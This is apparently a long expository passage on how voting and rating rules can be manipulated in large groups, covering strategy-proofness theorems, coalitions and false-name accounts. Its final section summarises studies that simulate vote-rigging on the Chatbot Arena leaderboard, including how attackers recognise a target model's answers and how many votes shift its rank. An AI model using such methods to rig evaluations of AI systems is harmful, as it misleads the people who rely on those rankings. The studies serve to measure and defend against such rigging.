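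The argument holds only if every report has a positive probability. Suppose b wins whenever anyone ranks c first. A rater who is certain that nobody else will do so can make b win by ranking c first, however large the group is. But if each of 10,000 others has even a 0.1 per cent chance of ranking c first, at least one of them almost certainly will, so the rater has almost no influence.

Every anonymous rule that picks a single result for everyone from a fixed list of alternatives is therefore strategy-proof in the large. Plurality and Borda qualify, and so does a rule that elects the alternative with the *fewest* votes. Azevedo and Budish note that this holds trivially, because each voter's influence on the result tends to zero, and they suggest that their standard is not useful for voting.

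They propose a stricter version, which adds that for each true preference there must be some misreport and some belief for which honesty is better by a margin that does not vanish as the group grows. Uniform-price auctions meet this condition because a bidder who bids far too low wins no bonds, but voting rules fail it. For voting, they point to the economist Gabriel Carroll, who compares rules by how quickly the incentive to misreport vanishes.

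### The odd-or-even rule

An extreme case shows that the expected gain can vanish even when almost every profile is manipulable. Suppose a wins if an even number of raters name it, and b wins if the number is odd. At every profile, each rater who prefers the losing alternative could make it win by switching. The only safe profiles are those where everybody prefers the winner, so the manipulable share is almost 100 per cent in a group of any size. This rule uses odd and even counts to decide every outcome, whereas the parity rule described earlier used them only to settle cycles.

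Suppose a rater does not know the others' reports and believes that each other rater names a with probability p. Each additional rater multiplies the gap between the probability of an even count and that of an odd count by 1 − 2p. A misreport can therefore raise the chance of a preferred result by at most |1 − 2p|^(n−1). With 100 raters and p = 0.3, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with a gain of 0.04 in the plurality example with the same number of raters. By this measure, the odd-or-even rule looks far safer than plurality, even though changing any single report always changes the odd-or-even result.

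The rater is always pivotal but has no idea which report will help. A rater who learns the count of everyone else's reports before submitting their own can choose the winner, whereas under plurality the same leak would help only in a near tie. The rule also ignores what the raters want. If all the raters in a group of 101 name a, b wins. For a rule with one common result, a vanishing expected gain therefore shows that an uninformed rater cannot steer the result, but not that the rule uses honest reports sensibly or resists manipulation by a well-informed rater.

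### If the report matters at all

A more basic objection is that the benefit of an honest report also vanishes as the group grows. The rater who ranks c, a, b gains 0.004 by naming a and nothing by naming c. If this rater is going to vote anyway, naming a is the better choice, and it would still be better if the gain were 0.000004.

On this view, a rater should consider only the cases in which the report makes a difference and choose the report that is better in those cases. According to McMurray (2017), much of the literature treats this focus on pivotal cases, even rare ones, as a hallmark of rational voting. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) builds its account on this focus. Its voters act on their preferences and on how they perceive the *relative* chances of different pairs of candidates being in contention. In an equilibrium, their votes produce a result that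 justifies those perceptions.

A calculation for plurality shows why only relative chances matter. Give the rater a utility of 1 for c, v for a and 0 for b. Let P(ab) be the probability that one extra vote decides between a and b, and define P(ac) and P(bc) in the same way. Compared with not voting, a vote for c is worth P(ac)(1 − v) + P(bc). A vote for a is worth P(ab)v − P(ac)(1 − v), since it helps against b but hurts if the race is against c. The vote for a is therefore better if

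P(ab)v > 2P(ac)(1 − v) + P(bc).

Dividing all three probabilities by a million leaves this comparison unchanged. If v is 0.6 and the two races involving c are equally likely to be close, the rater should desert c when a close race between a and b is more than three times as likely as either of the others.

A large group can even strengthen the case for a misreport. Suppose everyone knows that each rater names a with probability 40 per cent, b with 40 per cent and c with 20 per cent. As the number of raters, n, grows, the chance of a near tie between a and b falls like 1/√n, while the chance of a near tie for first place involving c falls exponentially. With 1,000 raters, a near tie between a and b is already more than 10²⁰ times as likely. As more raters join, a rater who prefers c expects to gain less by naming a or b instead, but becomes more certain that doing so is the better choice.

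This conclusion is weaker when the rater is uncertain how much support each alternative has. All three chances then fall like 1/n, so their ratios approach fixed values instead of growing without bound. If the rater thinks every division of support among the three alternatives is equally likely, the three chances are equal, and the condition above would require v to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a second choice. A rater with no idea which alternatives are in contention should therefore vote honestly under plurality, even when they consider only the cases in which their vote matters.

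In *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, Myatt (2004) studies a case between these extremes. In his model, voters want to remove a disliked incumbent and must unite behind one of two challengers to do it. No voter knows which challenger is more popular, and each has only private hints, such as conversations with friends. Earlier theories, which assumed that everyone knows each candidate's chances, mostly predicted that one challenger would lose all support.

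Myatt finds that voters switch only in part, because each voter becomes *more* cautious about switching when others switch. If the others vote honestly, a challenger needs a large lead in true support to tie with the incumbent. The situation in which the first challenger ties is then very different from the one in which the second does, and a voter's hints may show that one is much more likely than the other. If the others switch readily, a small lead is enough because hints and switching magnify it. The two situations are then similar and about equally likely, so the voter has less reason to desert their favourite.

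### The cost of working out a misreport

The standard reply to the argument from pivotal cases is that misreporting takes effort. A rater has to learn how the rule works, find out what the others are likely to report and calculate the best response. Azevedo and Budish show that if this effort leaves the rater worse off by any fixed amount, however small, then honest reporting is better in a large enough group under a procedure that is strategy-proof in the large. They also allow the loss to come from a dislike of lying.

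In the opening example, suppose a win for a instead of b is worth $100 to the rater, and working out the misreport takes $1 worth of time. If support is known to be even, the expected gain from misreporting falls below $1 at about 1,600 raters. If a's support is known only to be between 46 and 56 per cent, the expected gain falls below $1 at about 500 raters.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on which costs and benefits are specific to misreporting. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) gives a classic formula for deciding whether to vote, in which a person votes if pV + D ≥ G. Here p is the probability of being pivotal, V is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the value of doing one's civic duty, and G is the cost of voting, including the cost of getting and processing information. In a large group pV is tiny, so people who vote must do so mainly out of civic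 duty.

If D rewards a person simply for taking part, it is the same for an honest and a dishonest report, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Neither does an annotator's wage if the pay doesn't depend on the answer. The argument from pivotal cases then applies in full to anyone who already knows which alternatives are in contention. If D instead comes from saying what one really thinks, a misreport forfeits some of it, and in a large group even a slight preference for sincerity outweighs the expected gain from misreporting.

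The effort needed to get information also varies. A rater who would have to conduct a private poll will not bother, but one who reads in the newspaper that c has no chance has almost nothing left to find out. One well-informed organiser can do the calculation for thousands of others and tell them to name a.

With 10,000 raters, the supporter of c in the opening example gives up 40 cents by being honest, less than many people would pay to avoid a moment's thought or a small lie. But under a rule with one common result, a rater who misreports out of habit, spite or bad advice also loses almost nothing. So there is little to stop a popular alternative from losing because its supporters wrongly think it has no chance, the danger that Conitzer and Walsh describe.

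## Can a rule make honesty exactly optimal in a large group?

An uncertain rater in a large group has little to gain from a misreport, but if misreporting has no other drawback, even a tiny expected gain is a reason to do it. A rule would remove that reason if it made the expected gain exactly zero. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out eliminating the gain at every profile, but a rater who cannot see the other reports cares only about the average gain across profiles. Perhaps a rule could balance the profiles where a misreport helps against those where it hurts, so that honesty is best on average.

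### Honesty under every i.i.d. belief

A rater holds an *i.i.d. belief* if they regard the others' rankings as independent draws from one distribution. A rule is strategy-proof under all i.i.d. beliefs if honesty maximises the rater's expected utility for every such distribution and every set of utilities that fits their ranking. This standard is weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness, but in *Manipulation in elections with uncertain preferences* (2011), the economist Andrew McLennan showed that with at least three alternatives, random dictatorship is still the only anonymous and *Pareto efficient* rule that meets it. A rule is Pareto efficient if it never picks an alternative that everyone ranks below the same other one.

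The proof starts with a rater who swaps two neighbours in their ranking, x and y. If a line is drawn across the ranking anywhere except between x and y, the swap does not change which alternatives lie above it. Some raters care almost entirely about getting one of those alternatives, and they must not gain from making the swap or reversing it. The swap therefore leaves the chance that one of those alternatives is chosen unchanged on average. Moving the line one place at a time shows that the average chance of each alternative other than x and y is also unchanged.

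The average effect of the swap depends on the rater's belief, and the rule must work for every belief. Since the rule is anonymous, the effect depends only on the tally of the other reports. Its average is a polynomial in the probabilities of the different rankings, with one coefficient for each possible tally. A polynomial that is zero for every belief has only zero coefficients, so the swap leaves the other alternatives' chances unchanged at every profile. Plurality violates this condition, because a rater who ranks c, a, b and swaps c with a can turn a win for b into a win for a, although the swap did not involve b.

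The rest of the proof takes four steps:

- Suppose one rater swaps x and y while another swaps a different pair. If the second swap altered the effect of the first, the difference would have to shift probability only among alternatives that belong to both pairs. The pairs share at most one alternative, and a shift needs two. So the effect of swapping x and y depends only on how the other raters rank x against y.
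- Suppose a rater with z in first place swaps x and y lower down. Move z to the top of everyone else's ranking, keeping x and y in the same order. Efficiency now makes z certain to win, so the swap has no effect. By the first step, it had no effect at the original profile either.
- Only first choices therefore matter, and the chance of x depends only on how many raters name x.
- If a rater switches from b to a, then a gains exactly the probability that b loses. A third alternative can absorb the remaining votes, so this holds for any combination of totals for a and b, and every vote must be worth the same. No votes give no chance of winning and n votes give certainty, so each vote is worth 1/n.

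With two alternatives there is nothing to absorb the remaining votes, so the last step fails and majority voting survives.

Giving up some efficiency does not help much. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) requires only that, for at least one profile where everyone ranks an alternative first, that alternative wins with probability at least 1 − η. Even then, every alternative's chance of winning must stay within a constant times η of its chance under random dictatorship, and the constant does not grow with the number of raters. Adding error terms to McLennan's proof would give a bound of order ηn for n raters, which is useless for a million raters unless η is below about one in a million.

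The demand that honesty be optimal under *all* i.i.d. beliefs is open to question, but excluding only the implausible beliefs does not avoid the result. The proof still works if raters hold only beliefs very close to one particular distribution, as long as every belief in that small range is allowed, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a small range is zero everywhere. Avoiding the result would require a much sparser set of beliefs.

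### How small can the gain be?

A designer might accept a rule that lets raters gain only a tiny amount by misreporting. Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, measures a voting rule by the most any rater could expect to gain from a misreport under any i.i.d. belief, with utilities between 0 and 1. In his version of the earlier plurality example, with 10,000 raters, a misreport benefits the rater with a probability of 0.8 per cent. The gain is twice as large as in the earlier example because Carroll breaks ties alphabetically, so one vote can turn a certain loss into a certain win.

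More alternatives can make plurality worse by this measure. If all q alternatives have nearly equal support, the top two get only about n/q votes each, and the difference between their totals varies less, so a near tie is more likely. Carroll calculates that the chance of a useful near tie is about ½√(q/(πn)). With 20 alternatives and 10,000 raters, that is 1.3 per cent.

Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, report that Carroll also proved a variant of McLennan's theorem for rules that don't use chance. The variant applies if the permitted gain shrinks faster than n^(−3/2), which is one millionth for 10,000 raters. The restriction to rules without chance is the obvious assumption to challenge.

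Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, use chance to limit the gain at every profile, even for a rater who knows all the other reports. They start with any ordinary voting rule and blur it in three steps:

1. For each alternative, find the smallest number of reports that would have to change for the ordinary rule to pick it. For the ordinary winner this distance is zero.
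2. Give the alternative a weight of 1 minus a small constant times its distance, or zero if that is negative.
3. Draw the result with probabilities proportional to the weights.

One report changes each distance by at most 1, so it can shift the probabilities only slightly. To keep the gain below ε, the constant has to be about ε/(q(q + 1)). With 100 million raters, three alternatives and ε = 0.001, an alternative has no chance of being chosen if more than about 12,000 reports would have to change for it to win.

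Under plurality, the true winner is certain to win with a lead of about 24,000 votes, which is tiny in an election of this size. Birrell and Pass put the figure at 12,500, but moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two. They also show that some error near a tie is unavoidable. If a rule picked the exact winner with high probability at every profile, one report could change the result in a close race, and a voter could then gain more by misreporting than the small amount permitted.

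The drawback of this method is severe when ε is close to 1/n. With three alternatives and ε = 1/n, an alternative loses all its weight only if it is 12n reports away from winning, and there are only n reports. All three alternatives then have nearly the same weight, and the rule is close to picking one at random. If ε is 1,200/n, alternatives more than about 1 per cent of the group away from winning have no chance. For a million raters, that ε is a permitted gain of 0.0012.

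Birrell and Pass claim that if raters can gain only less than 1/(nq³) by misreporting, the old impossibility result applies and the rule must be one of Gibbard's lotteries over unilateral and duple rules. This cannot be right as stated. Suppose a rule runs plurality with probability ε and random dictatorship otherwise. Nobody can gain more than ε, which can be set below 1/(nq³). But a rater who is almost indifferent between their first and second choices can gain slightly at some profiles, so the rule is not strategy-proof and cannot be one of Gibbard's lotteries.

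The error is that their proof checks honesty only for raters with evenly spaced utilities, while Gibbard's theorem requires it for all utilities. A correct version would have to say the rule is *close* to one of the lotteries. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung and colleagues), which shares an author with the earlier paper, gives the threshold as 1/n² instead of 1/n.

The gains from misreporting are very small. If the result is worth $1,000 to a rater in a group of 10,000, then 1/n of that is 10 cents, n^(−3/2) of it is a tenth of a cent, and 1/n² of it is a thousandth of a cent. A designer who can tolerate gains of a few dollars can ignore these theorems, but they matter to one who wants honesty to be optimal even for a rater with no other reason to be honest.

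### When every ranking seems equally likely

The set containing only the uniform belief, that the other raters form an impartial culture, is sparse. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible voting rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) showed that a large class of rules make honesty optimal under this belief.

For example, suppose the rule is plurality with random tie-breaking, and a rater has no reason to expect the others to favour any alternative over another. Naming a instead of c then swaps their chances of winning. Whichever of the two the rater names has the better chance, so the rater should name their favourite.

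This depends on support for the alternatives being almost exactly equal. Suppose a rater in a group of 10,000 estimates support for a, b and c at 34, 34 and 32 per cent. A near tie for first place between a and b is then more than 200 times as likely as one between a and c. Suppose also that the rater ranks c first, a second and b last, and that b is worth nothing to them. By the earlier condition for deserting a favourite, they should name a if it is worth more than about 1 per cent as much to them as c.

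Majumdar and Sen found that no reasonable rule without chance is strategy-proof for a large set of other beliefs in which the raters' preferences are independent. The uniform belief is therefore the assumption to question, since any rater who has seen a poll will have given it up.

### Coarse beliefs

Leung and colleagues allow many beliefs but require them to be *coarse*, meaning that all their probabilities are multiples of some step, such as 5 per cent. Any two different beliefs therefore differ by at least one step in some probability. They argue that people think in rough categories, and that the probabilities in a belief based on 20 observed rankings are multiples of 5 per cent anyway. Their results also cover a rater who is unsure which of several coarse beliefs is right.

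Their rule, *Repeated Plurality Elimination*, uses full rankings and a margin somewhat larger than √n, such as n^0.6:

1. Count first choices.
2. Eliminate every alternative whose total is more than the margin below the highest.
3. Delete the eliminated alternatives from all the rankings, so that each rater's vote passes to their best remaining alternative, and count again.
4. When a count eliminates nobody, pick the alternative with the most votes.

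For 10,000 raters, n^0.6 is 251. The table shows a possible run.

| | First count | Second count | Third count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2,900 | 3,000 | – |
| b | 2,800 | 3,550 | 4,960 |
| c | 2,750 | 3,450 | **5,040** |
| d | 1,550 | – | – |
| Lowest total that survives | 2,649 | 3,299 | 4,789 |

The first count eliminates d and the second eliminates a, which would have won under ordinary plurality. In the third count, b is within the margin of c, so both survive, and c wins because it has more votes. No total comes within 100 votes of the cutoff, so no single misreport could change which alternatives are eliminated. Once only two alternatives remain, a rater does best by voting honestly.

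Coarse beliefs make a rater expect this kind of gap. If probabilities come in steps of 5 per cent, the rater thinks two alternatives are either exactly level or at least 5 points apart. The totals of level alternatives usually differ by an amount of order √n, which is within the margin. If one alternative is 5 points behind, its expected deficit is n/20, which is far outside the margin in a large group. Either way, the rater thinks it very unlikely that any total will land on the cutoff.

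The rater expects the remaining options to be exactly tied at the final count, and honesty is optimal under plurality in that case. A rater who ranks c, a, b and thinks the others are evenly split between a and b no longer needs to rank a first, because the rule eliminates c and passes the vote to a.

Leung and colleagues prove that the expected gain from a misreport is exponentially small in a power of n, once the group is large enough for the step size. That power can be low, so the choice of margin matters. The table below compares two margins for raters whose beliefs come in steps of 5 per cent. The second row assumes three equally popular alternatives, and the last requires the margin to be at most half the smallest expected deficit.

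| | Margin n^0.6 | Margin n^0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for 10,000 raters | 251 votes | 1,000 votes |
| Chance that two level totals differ by more than this | 0.2% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Raters needed | about 10,000 | about 2.6 million |

The wider margin gives much better protection but needs a far larger group. It also lets the rule pick an alternative further behind the plurality winner, since the rule guarantees only that the chosen alternative's first-choice total is within one margin of the highest. Another drawback is that moving an alternative up in a ranking can make it lose, by changing which rivals survive. Ordinary instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first choices in each round, has the same flaw.

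### Making the gain exactly zero

To remove any remaining gain from misreporting, Leung and colleagues very occasionally replace the rule with a *punishing rule*, the lottery described earlier that draws one rater and picks from their ranking with probabilities proportional to Borda points. Under this rule, any misreport strictly lowers the rater's expected utility.

Suppose a rater's utilities for any two alternatives differ by at least 0.05. With three alternatives, a misreport that swaps two adjacent ones in the ranking moves a third of the probability from the better to the worse, but only if the rater is drawn. With n raters, the expected loss under the punishing rule is therefore at least 0.05/(3n). The punishing rule has to run often enough for this loss to outweigh the possible gain under the main rule. If that gain is at most 10⁻³⁰ and there are three million raters, running the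 punishing rule with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² is enough to make honesty exactly optimal.

The same method does not work for ordinary plurality. With 10,000 raters and the earlier expected gain of 0.004, the punishing rule would have to run about 2,400 times as often as plurality, so the group would in effect be choosing by lottery.

The assumption of coarse beliefs is the weak point. With 10,000 raters and a margin of 251, a rater who thinks c is 2.5 points behind expects c to land almost exactly on the cutoff. The probability that one report decides whether c survives is then about 0.5 per cent, as high as that of an exact tie between two of three equally popular alternatives under plurality. If a rater thinks c's deficit could be anything from 0 to 10 points, the probability is of order 1/n, again as under plurality. A single report now matters at the cutoff rather than at a tie,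 so the rule works only if no rater thinks an alternative could land on the cutoff.

The theory also makes the odd assumption that raters think about the others in steps of 5 per cent but respond to a punishment that has a probability of 10⁻²².

### Random checks

Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, use a similar punishment but drop both the elimination rounds and the coarse beliefs. They compare it to the random audits that deter tax evasion. Their mechanism works with any anonymous voting rule based on rankings:

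1. Collect a full ranking from every rater.
2. With probability 1 − p, apply the ordinary rule, such as Borda.
3. With probability p, draw one rater and two alternatives at random, and pick whichever of the two that rater ranked higher.

Any misreport reverses the order of at least one pair. With three alternatives, the random check picks that pair one time in three and that rater one time in n. If the two alternatives differ in utility by γ, the misreport costs at least pγ/(3n). Under the ordinary rule it can gain at most 1, and only in a near tie. Honesty is therefore optimal if

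pγ/(3n) ≥ (1 − p) × (chance of a near tie).

Núñez and Pivato assume that n times the chance of a near tie tends to zero under every belief a rater might hold, so p can shrink to zero while the inequality still holds for any fixed γ. As the group grows, the probability that the mechanism agrees with the ordinary rule on honest reports approaches 1 at every profile. So does the probability that a randomly chosen rater finds honesty optimal, since only raters who are nearly indifferent between two alternatives have a reason to misreport. If every rater's utility gaps exceed some fixed minimum, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium in a large enough group, meaning nobody gains by misreporting when the others are honest.

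Beliefs need not be i.i.d., so a rater may expect others to copy one another. The assumption about near ties is much harder to accept, because it fails under an impartial culture, where the chance of a near tie is of order 1/√n. Núñez and Pivato are not troubled by this failure because they consider an impartial culture an implausible model of a real society.

It also fails under ordinary uncertainty about how popular the alternatives are, because the chance of a tie is then of order 1/n, and n times that does not tend to zero. Ord puts the chance of a tie at 0.2/n for a rater who gives the underdog a 10 per cent chance of winning. If γ is 0.5, the largest value possible when three alternatives are evenly spaced, the random check must then decide about 55 per cent of votes to satisfy the inequality, however large the group is.

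Núñez and Pivato propose a second condition for scoring rules, meant to cover raters who see a race as even but expect others to follow one another. It requires the typical margin between two alternatives to grow faster than n. But in their model each rater gives an alternative at most one point, so no margin can exceed n and no belief meets the condition. Their guarantee therefore applies mainly to raters who are almost certain that the vote will not be close.

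## What can a coalition, or one person with many accounts, do?

A single misreport almost never changes the result of a large vote, but raters can act together. If a hundred supporters of an alternative with no chance of winning agree to vote for their second choice instead, they can overturn a lead a hundred times as large as one of them could alone. Whether that is enough to change the result depends on how large leads usually are.

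### Why √n is the critical size

In a plurality vote among a million raters with three equally popular alternatives, the margin between any two alternatives has a standard deviation of about 816 votes, by the earlier formula. The winner leads the runner-up by about 488 votes on average, according to a formula in Pritchard and Slinko's *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*.

Suppose a leads b. About 167,000 of the million raters support c and prefer b to a. An organiser can overturn a lead of average size by getting about one in 340 of them to name b instead of c.

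The situation is very different if one alternative is clearly more popular. Suppose each rater names a with probability 36 per cent, b with 34 per cent and c with 30 per cent. The expected lead of a over b is then 20,000 votes, and chance moves it by only about 800 either way. The table shows how often a coalition of c's supporters, all with the runner-up as their second choice, could change the winner.

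| Coalition among a million raters | Three equally popular alternatives | Two-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 14% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 0 |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | practically 0 |
| 19,000 | practically 100% | 12% |
| 21,000 | practically 100% | 88% |

With a hundred million raters, the average lead between equally popular alternatives is about 4,900 votes, while a two-point lead is two million votes. In an even race, the coalition needed is ten times as large as with a million raters, but its share of the group falls from about 0.05 to 0.005 per cent. Against a two-point lead, the coalition has to be about 2 per cent of any large group.

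### From powerless to all-powerful

Computer scientists once hoped that some rules would resist coalitions because a successful set of misreports can be extremely hard to compute. *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) undermined this hope for scoring rules by showing that one can nearly always tell whether a coalition will succeed by comparing its size with n, the size of the group. The chance that a coalition can change the result tends to zero if the coalition grows more slowly than √n. If it grows faster than √n, even while remaining a vanishing share of the group, the chance that it can make *any* alternative win tends to 1.

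Xia and Conitzer proved a similar result for generalised scoring rules. According to *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), they left open only a small range of coalition sizes. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) filled this gap by studying coalitions of c√n raters, where c does not depend on n. As c rises, the coalition's chance of success climbs smoothly from 0 to 1.

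The proof that large coalitions succeed works for any anonymous rule. Suppose b wins at a third of all profiles. If raters' rankings are independent, then at almost every profile, changing at most some multiple of √n reports can make b win. Since the rule is anonymous, it doesn't matter which raters with a given ranking change their reports. A coalition several times larger than the number of changes will almost certainly contain enough raters with each ranking to make those changes.

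The proof gives a very conservative estimate of the coalition size needed. For three equally popular alternatives and a 90 per cent chance of success, it shows that about 386√n raters are enough, or 386,000 out of a million. Under plurality, about 1,700 randomly chosen raters of the million would be enough.

The opposite claim, that small coalitions are powerless, is false for some anonymous rules. Under the odd-or-even rule, for example, a single report always changes the result. Mossel and colleagues therefore prove the claim only for generalised scoring rules.

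Both parts assume that each alternative keeps at least some fixed chance of winning as the group grows. A two-point lead violates this assumption, because b's chance of beating a tends to zero. Mossel and colleagues point out that a coalition then has to be a fixed proportion of the group.

These theorems also concern what a coalition can do, whether or not its members would want to do it. Xia, by contrast, requires every member to prefer the new winner. Under an impartial culture, the chance that some coalition of at most k raters can gain is then of order k/√n for many common rules, so it grows roughly in proportion to k until k reaches about √n.

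Making the last-placed alternative win is much harder, because it has to overtake every rival. With q alternatives and k colluders among n raters, Xia finds that for most scoring rules the chance is of order (k/√n)^(q−1). For 100 colluders among a million raters and three alternatives, that is of order 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

### When the favourite is unknown

Coalitions succeed much less often under the impartial anonymous culture, where there is usually a clear favourite. Slinko's bound for one rater extends to coalitions. If k of the n raters collude, they can manipulate less than Ck/n of all tallies, where C depends only on the number of alternatives.

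Under plurality with three alternatives, a small coalition of k raters in a group of n can change the winner at a share of about 3k/n of all tallies. In a group of a million, a thousand colluders can change the winner at about 0.3 per cent of tallies, compared with 89 per cent of profiles under an impartial culture. With 20,000 colluders, the share of tallies rises to about 6 per cent.

The impartial anonymous culture assumption is better for choosing a rule before anything is known about the alternatives. Once polls or earlier rounds show that a race is close, the impartial culture assumption gives a better idea of what a coalition could achieve.

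### Which rules need the largest coalitions?

Pritchard and Slinko compare scoring rules by dividing the winner's average lead by the most that any one willing rater can take off it. This gives the average size of the coalition needed to close the gap under an impartial culture. The table applies their results to a million raters. *Half-approval* gives one point to each alternative in the top half of a rater's ranking, rounded down if the number of alternatives is odd, so with three alternatives it is the same as plurality.

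| Alternatives | Plurality | Borda | Half-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 488 | 846 | 488 |
| 4 | 366 | 472 | 423 |
| 5 | 299 | 352 | 366 |
| 10 | 170 | 203 | 284 |

Among scoring rules, Borda takes the largest coalition to manipulate when there are three or four alternatives, and half-approval does when there are five or more. With three alternatives, Borda takes a large coalition because each member can change the scores only a little. If first, second and third place earn 1, ½ and 0 points, a rater who prefers b to a can either raise b from second place to first or move a from second to last. Either change cuts a's lead over b by half a point. Under plurality, a supporter of c who prefers b to a can cut that lead by a full point by voting for b instead.

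Closing the gap is not always enough, because a third alternative may overtake both. Pritchard and Slinko give an example with six raters under Borda. Two rank the alternatives a b c, and the other four rank them b a c, b c a, c a b and c b a. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 5 for c. If the first two raters both move b to last place to help a, b falls to 5 points, but c, the alternative they like least, rises to 7 and wins.

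This danger is greatest under anti-plurality, where a rater can hurt the winner only by moving it to last place, which gives a point to whichever alternative was there before. With three alternatives and many raters under impartial culture, half of all profiles are therefore safe from coalitions of any size. Under every other scoring rule, some coalition can almost certainly gain. Pritchard and Slinko credit this result to Kim and Roush. Anti-plurality is thus the best scoring rule when judged by how often *any* coalition could succeed. When judged by how large a coalition must be to close the average lead between three alternatives, it is no better than plurality and well behind Borda.

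A third possible measure is the average size of the smallest successful coalition. Pritchard and Slinko intended to use it until they found that no rule is best by this measure. As a rule approaches anti-plurality, the average grows without limit. Only an enormous coalition can then manipulate some profiles, and these profiles dominate the average. Under anti-plurality itself, no coalition can manipulate them, so the average excludes them and is finite.

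The mathematician Donald Saari had reached a partly different ranking in 1990, using a geometric model of manipulation by very small groups. According to Pritchard and Slinko, he found Borda the least manipulable rule for three alternatives, but for four he found that giving one point to each rater's top two did better. He also expected Borda to do badly against large coordinated groups. Pritchard and Slinko's own figures don't support this expectation, and in them Borda was also the least manipulable rule for four alternatives. Because the models differ, neither result refutes the other.

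Instant-runoff voting shows the same conflict between measures. In simulations by Chamberlin with 1,000 raters and three alternatives, the average successful coalition had only 5.9 members under instant runoff, compared with 12.4 under plurality and 15.4 under Borda. These averages cover only the profiles at which all four of the rules he tested were manipulable. But instant runoff was manipulable at only about 30 per cent of profiles. Coalition size matters more to a designer who expects small, well-informed groups, while the share of manipulable profiles matters more if large coalitions are the main threat.

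### One person with many accounts

A coalition needs real people who share a preference and keep to the plan, but online, one person may be able to create extra accounts instead. In the even plurality vote among a million raters, overturning a's lead would take an average of about 488 false accounts naming b, the same as the number of c's supporters who would otherwise have to switch to b. Making the last-placed alternative win would take an average of about 980 false accounts.

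Strategy-proofness does not protect against a person with many accounts, because it assumes that each rater reports once. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under more than one identity. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof, since a person on the losing side can add votes. Random dictatorship is not false-name-proof either, since a person with a thousand extra accounts in a group of a million can raise the chance of their favourite being drawn by about a tenth of a percentage point while answering honestly on every account.

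False-name-proof rules exist. For instance, a group could keep the present arrangement unless everyone votes to change it. Extra accounts don't help anyone under this rule, because one vote against is enough to block the change and extra votes in favour can't override it. But in a large group, at least one person would object to almost every proposal and so block it. Large open votes therefore usually rely on controlling who can take part.

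### Tests on a public leaderboard

The website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes, much as RLHF developers do when they fit a reward model. A high rank is good publicity for a developer, and rising even a few places helps, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the top.

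Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. Their attacker recognised the target model's answers 95 per cent of the time, voted for that model whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise abstained. Moving one of the top five models up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, equal to about 0.2 per cent of the past votes, but the attacker had to look at 206,000 pairs of answers to find enough that included the target.

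In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of the same size, covering 129 models. Their attacker votes on every pair, including those without the target. This works because the site fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position relative to its rivals. In an idealised test in which the attacker knew which models had written the answers, 20,000 extra votes raised the target by about ten places on average, from around 92nd to 82nd. Voting dishonestly only on pairs that included the target raised it by about four places. When the target never appeared, it still rose five or six places.

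The later *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 were enough for a rise of two or three.

| Simulation | Existing votes | What the attacker added | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 votes, from 206,000 pairs viewed | 5th to 1st |
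| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 381 votes, from 24,000 pairs viewed | 129th to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 votes, one on every pair viewed | up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | under 2,000 votes | up 2 or 3 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | up to 10,000 votes | up as many as 20 places |

The 20,000 votes in the study by Min and colleagues correspond to the pairs viewed in the study by Huang and colleagues, not to the votes cast there. All three teams worked on stored data, not on the live site. Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the site's rankings.

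Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether having more votes makes a leaderboard safer. They varied the number of votes from a quarter of the original to twice the original, and found that an attacker had to add roughly the same percentage each time. This matches the case of a fixed lead, as expected, because they made the larger datasets by resampling the existing votes, which keeps the gaps between models about the same in percentage terms. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has over five million votes. If the same percentages applied there, a rise of two or three places would take up to 100,000 votes.

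When two models are almost level, far fewer votes can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes can change which models lead. Those votes were chosen as the most influential using the whole dataset, so the result shows how fragile the ranking is, not what an attacker could do by voting. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) finds similar fragility in seven sets of comparisons, where changes to fewer than 1 per cent of the comparisons substantially altered the rankings.

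### Defences

Huang and colleagues estimate that their attack would cost about $440 against a site with no defences, nearly all of it for training software to recognise the target's answers. Chatbot Arena already had some protection, including bot detection, and was adding logins after working with the researchers. Logins and limits on each account make the attack more expensive. If each account could view only 100 pairs, the move from fifth place to first would require 2,060 accounts.

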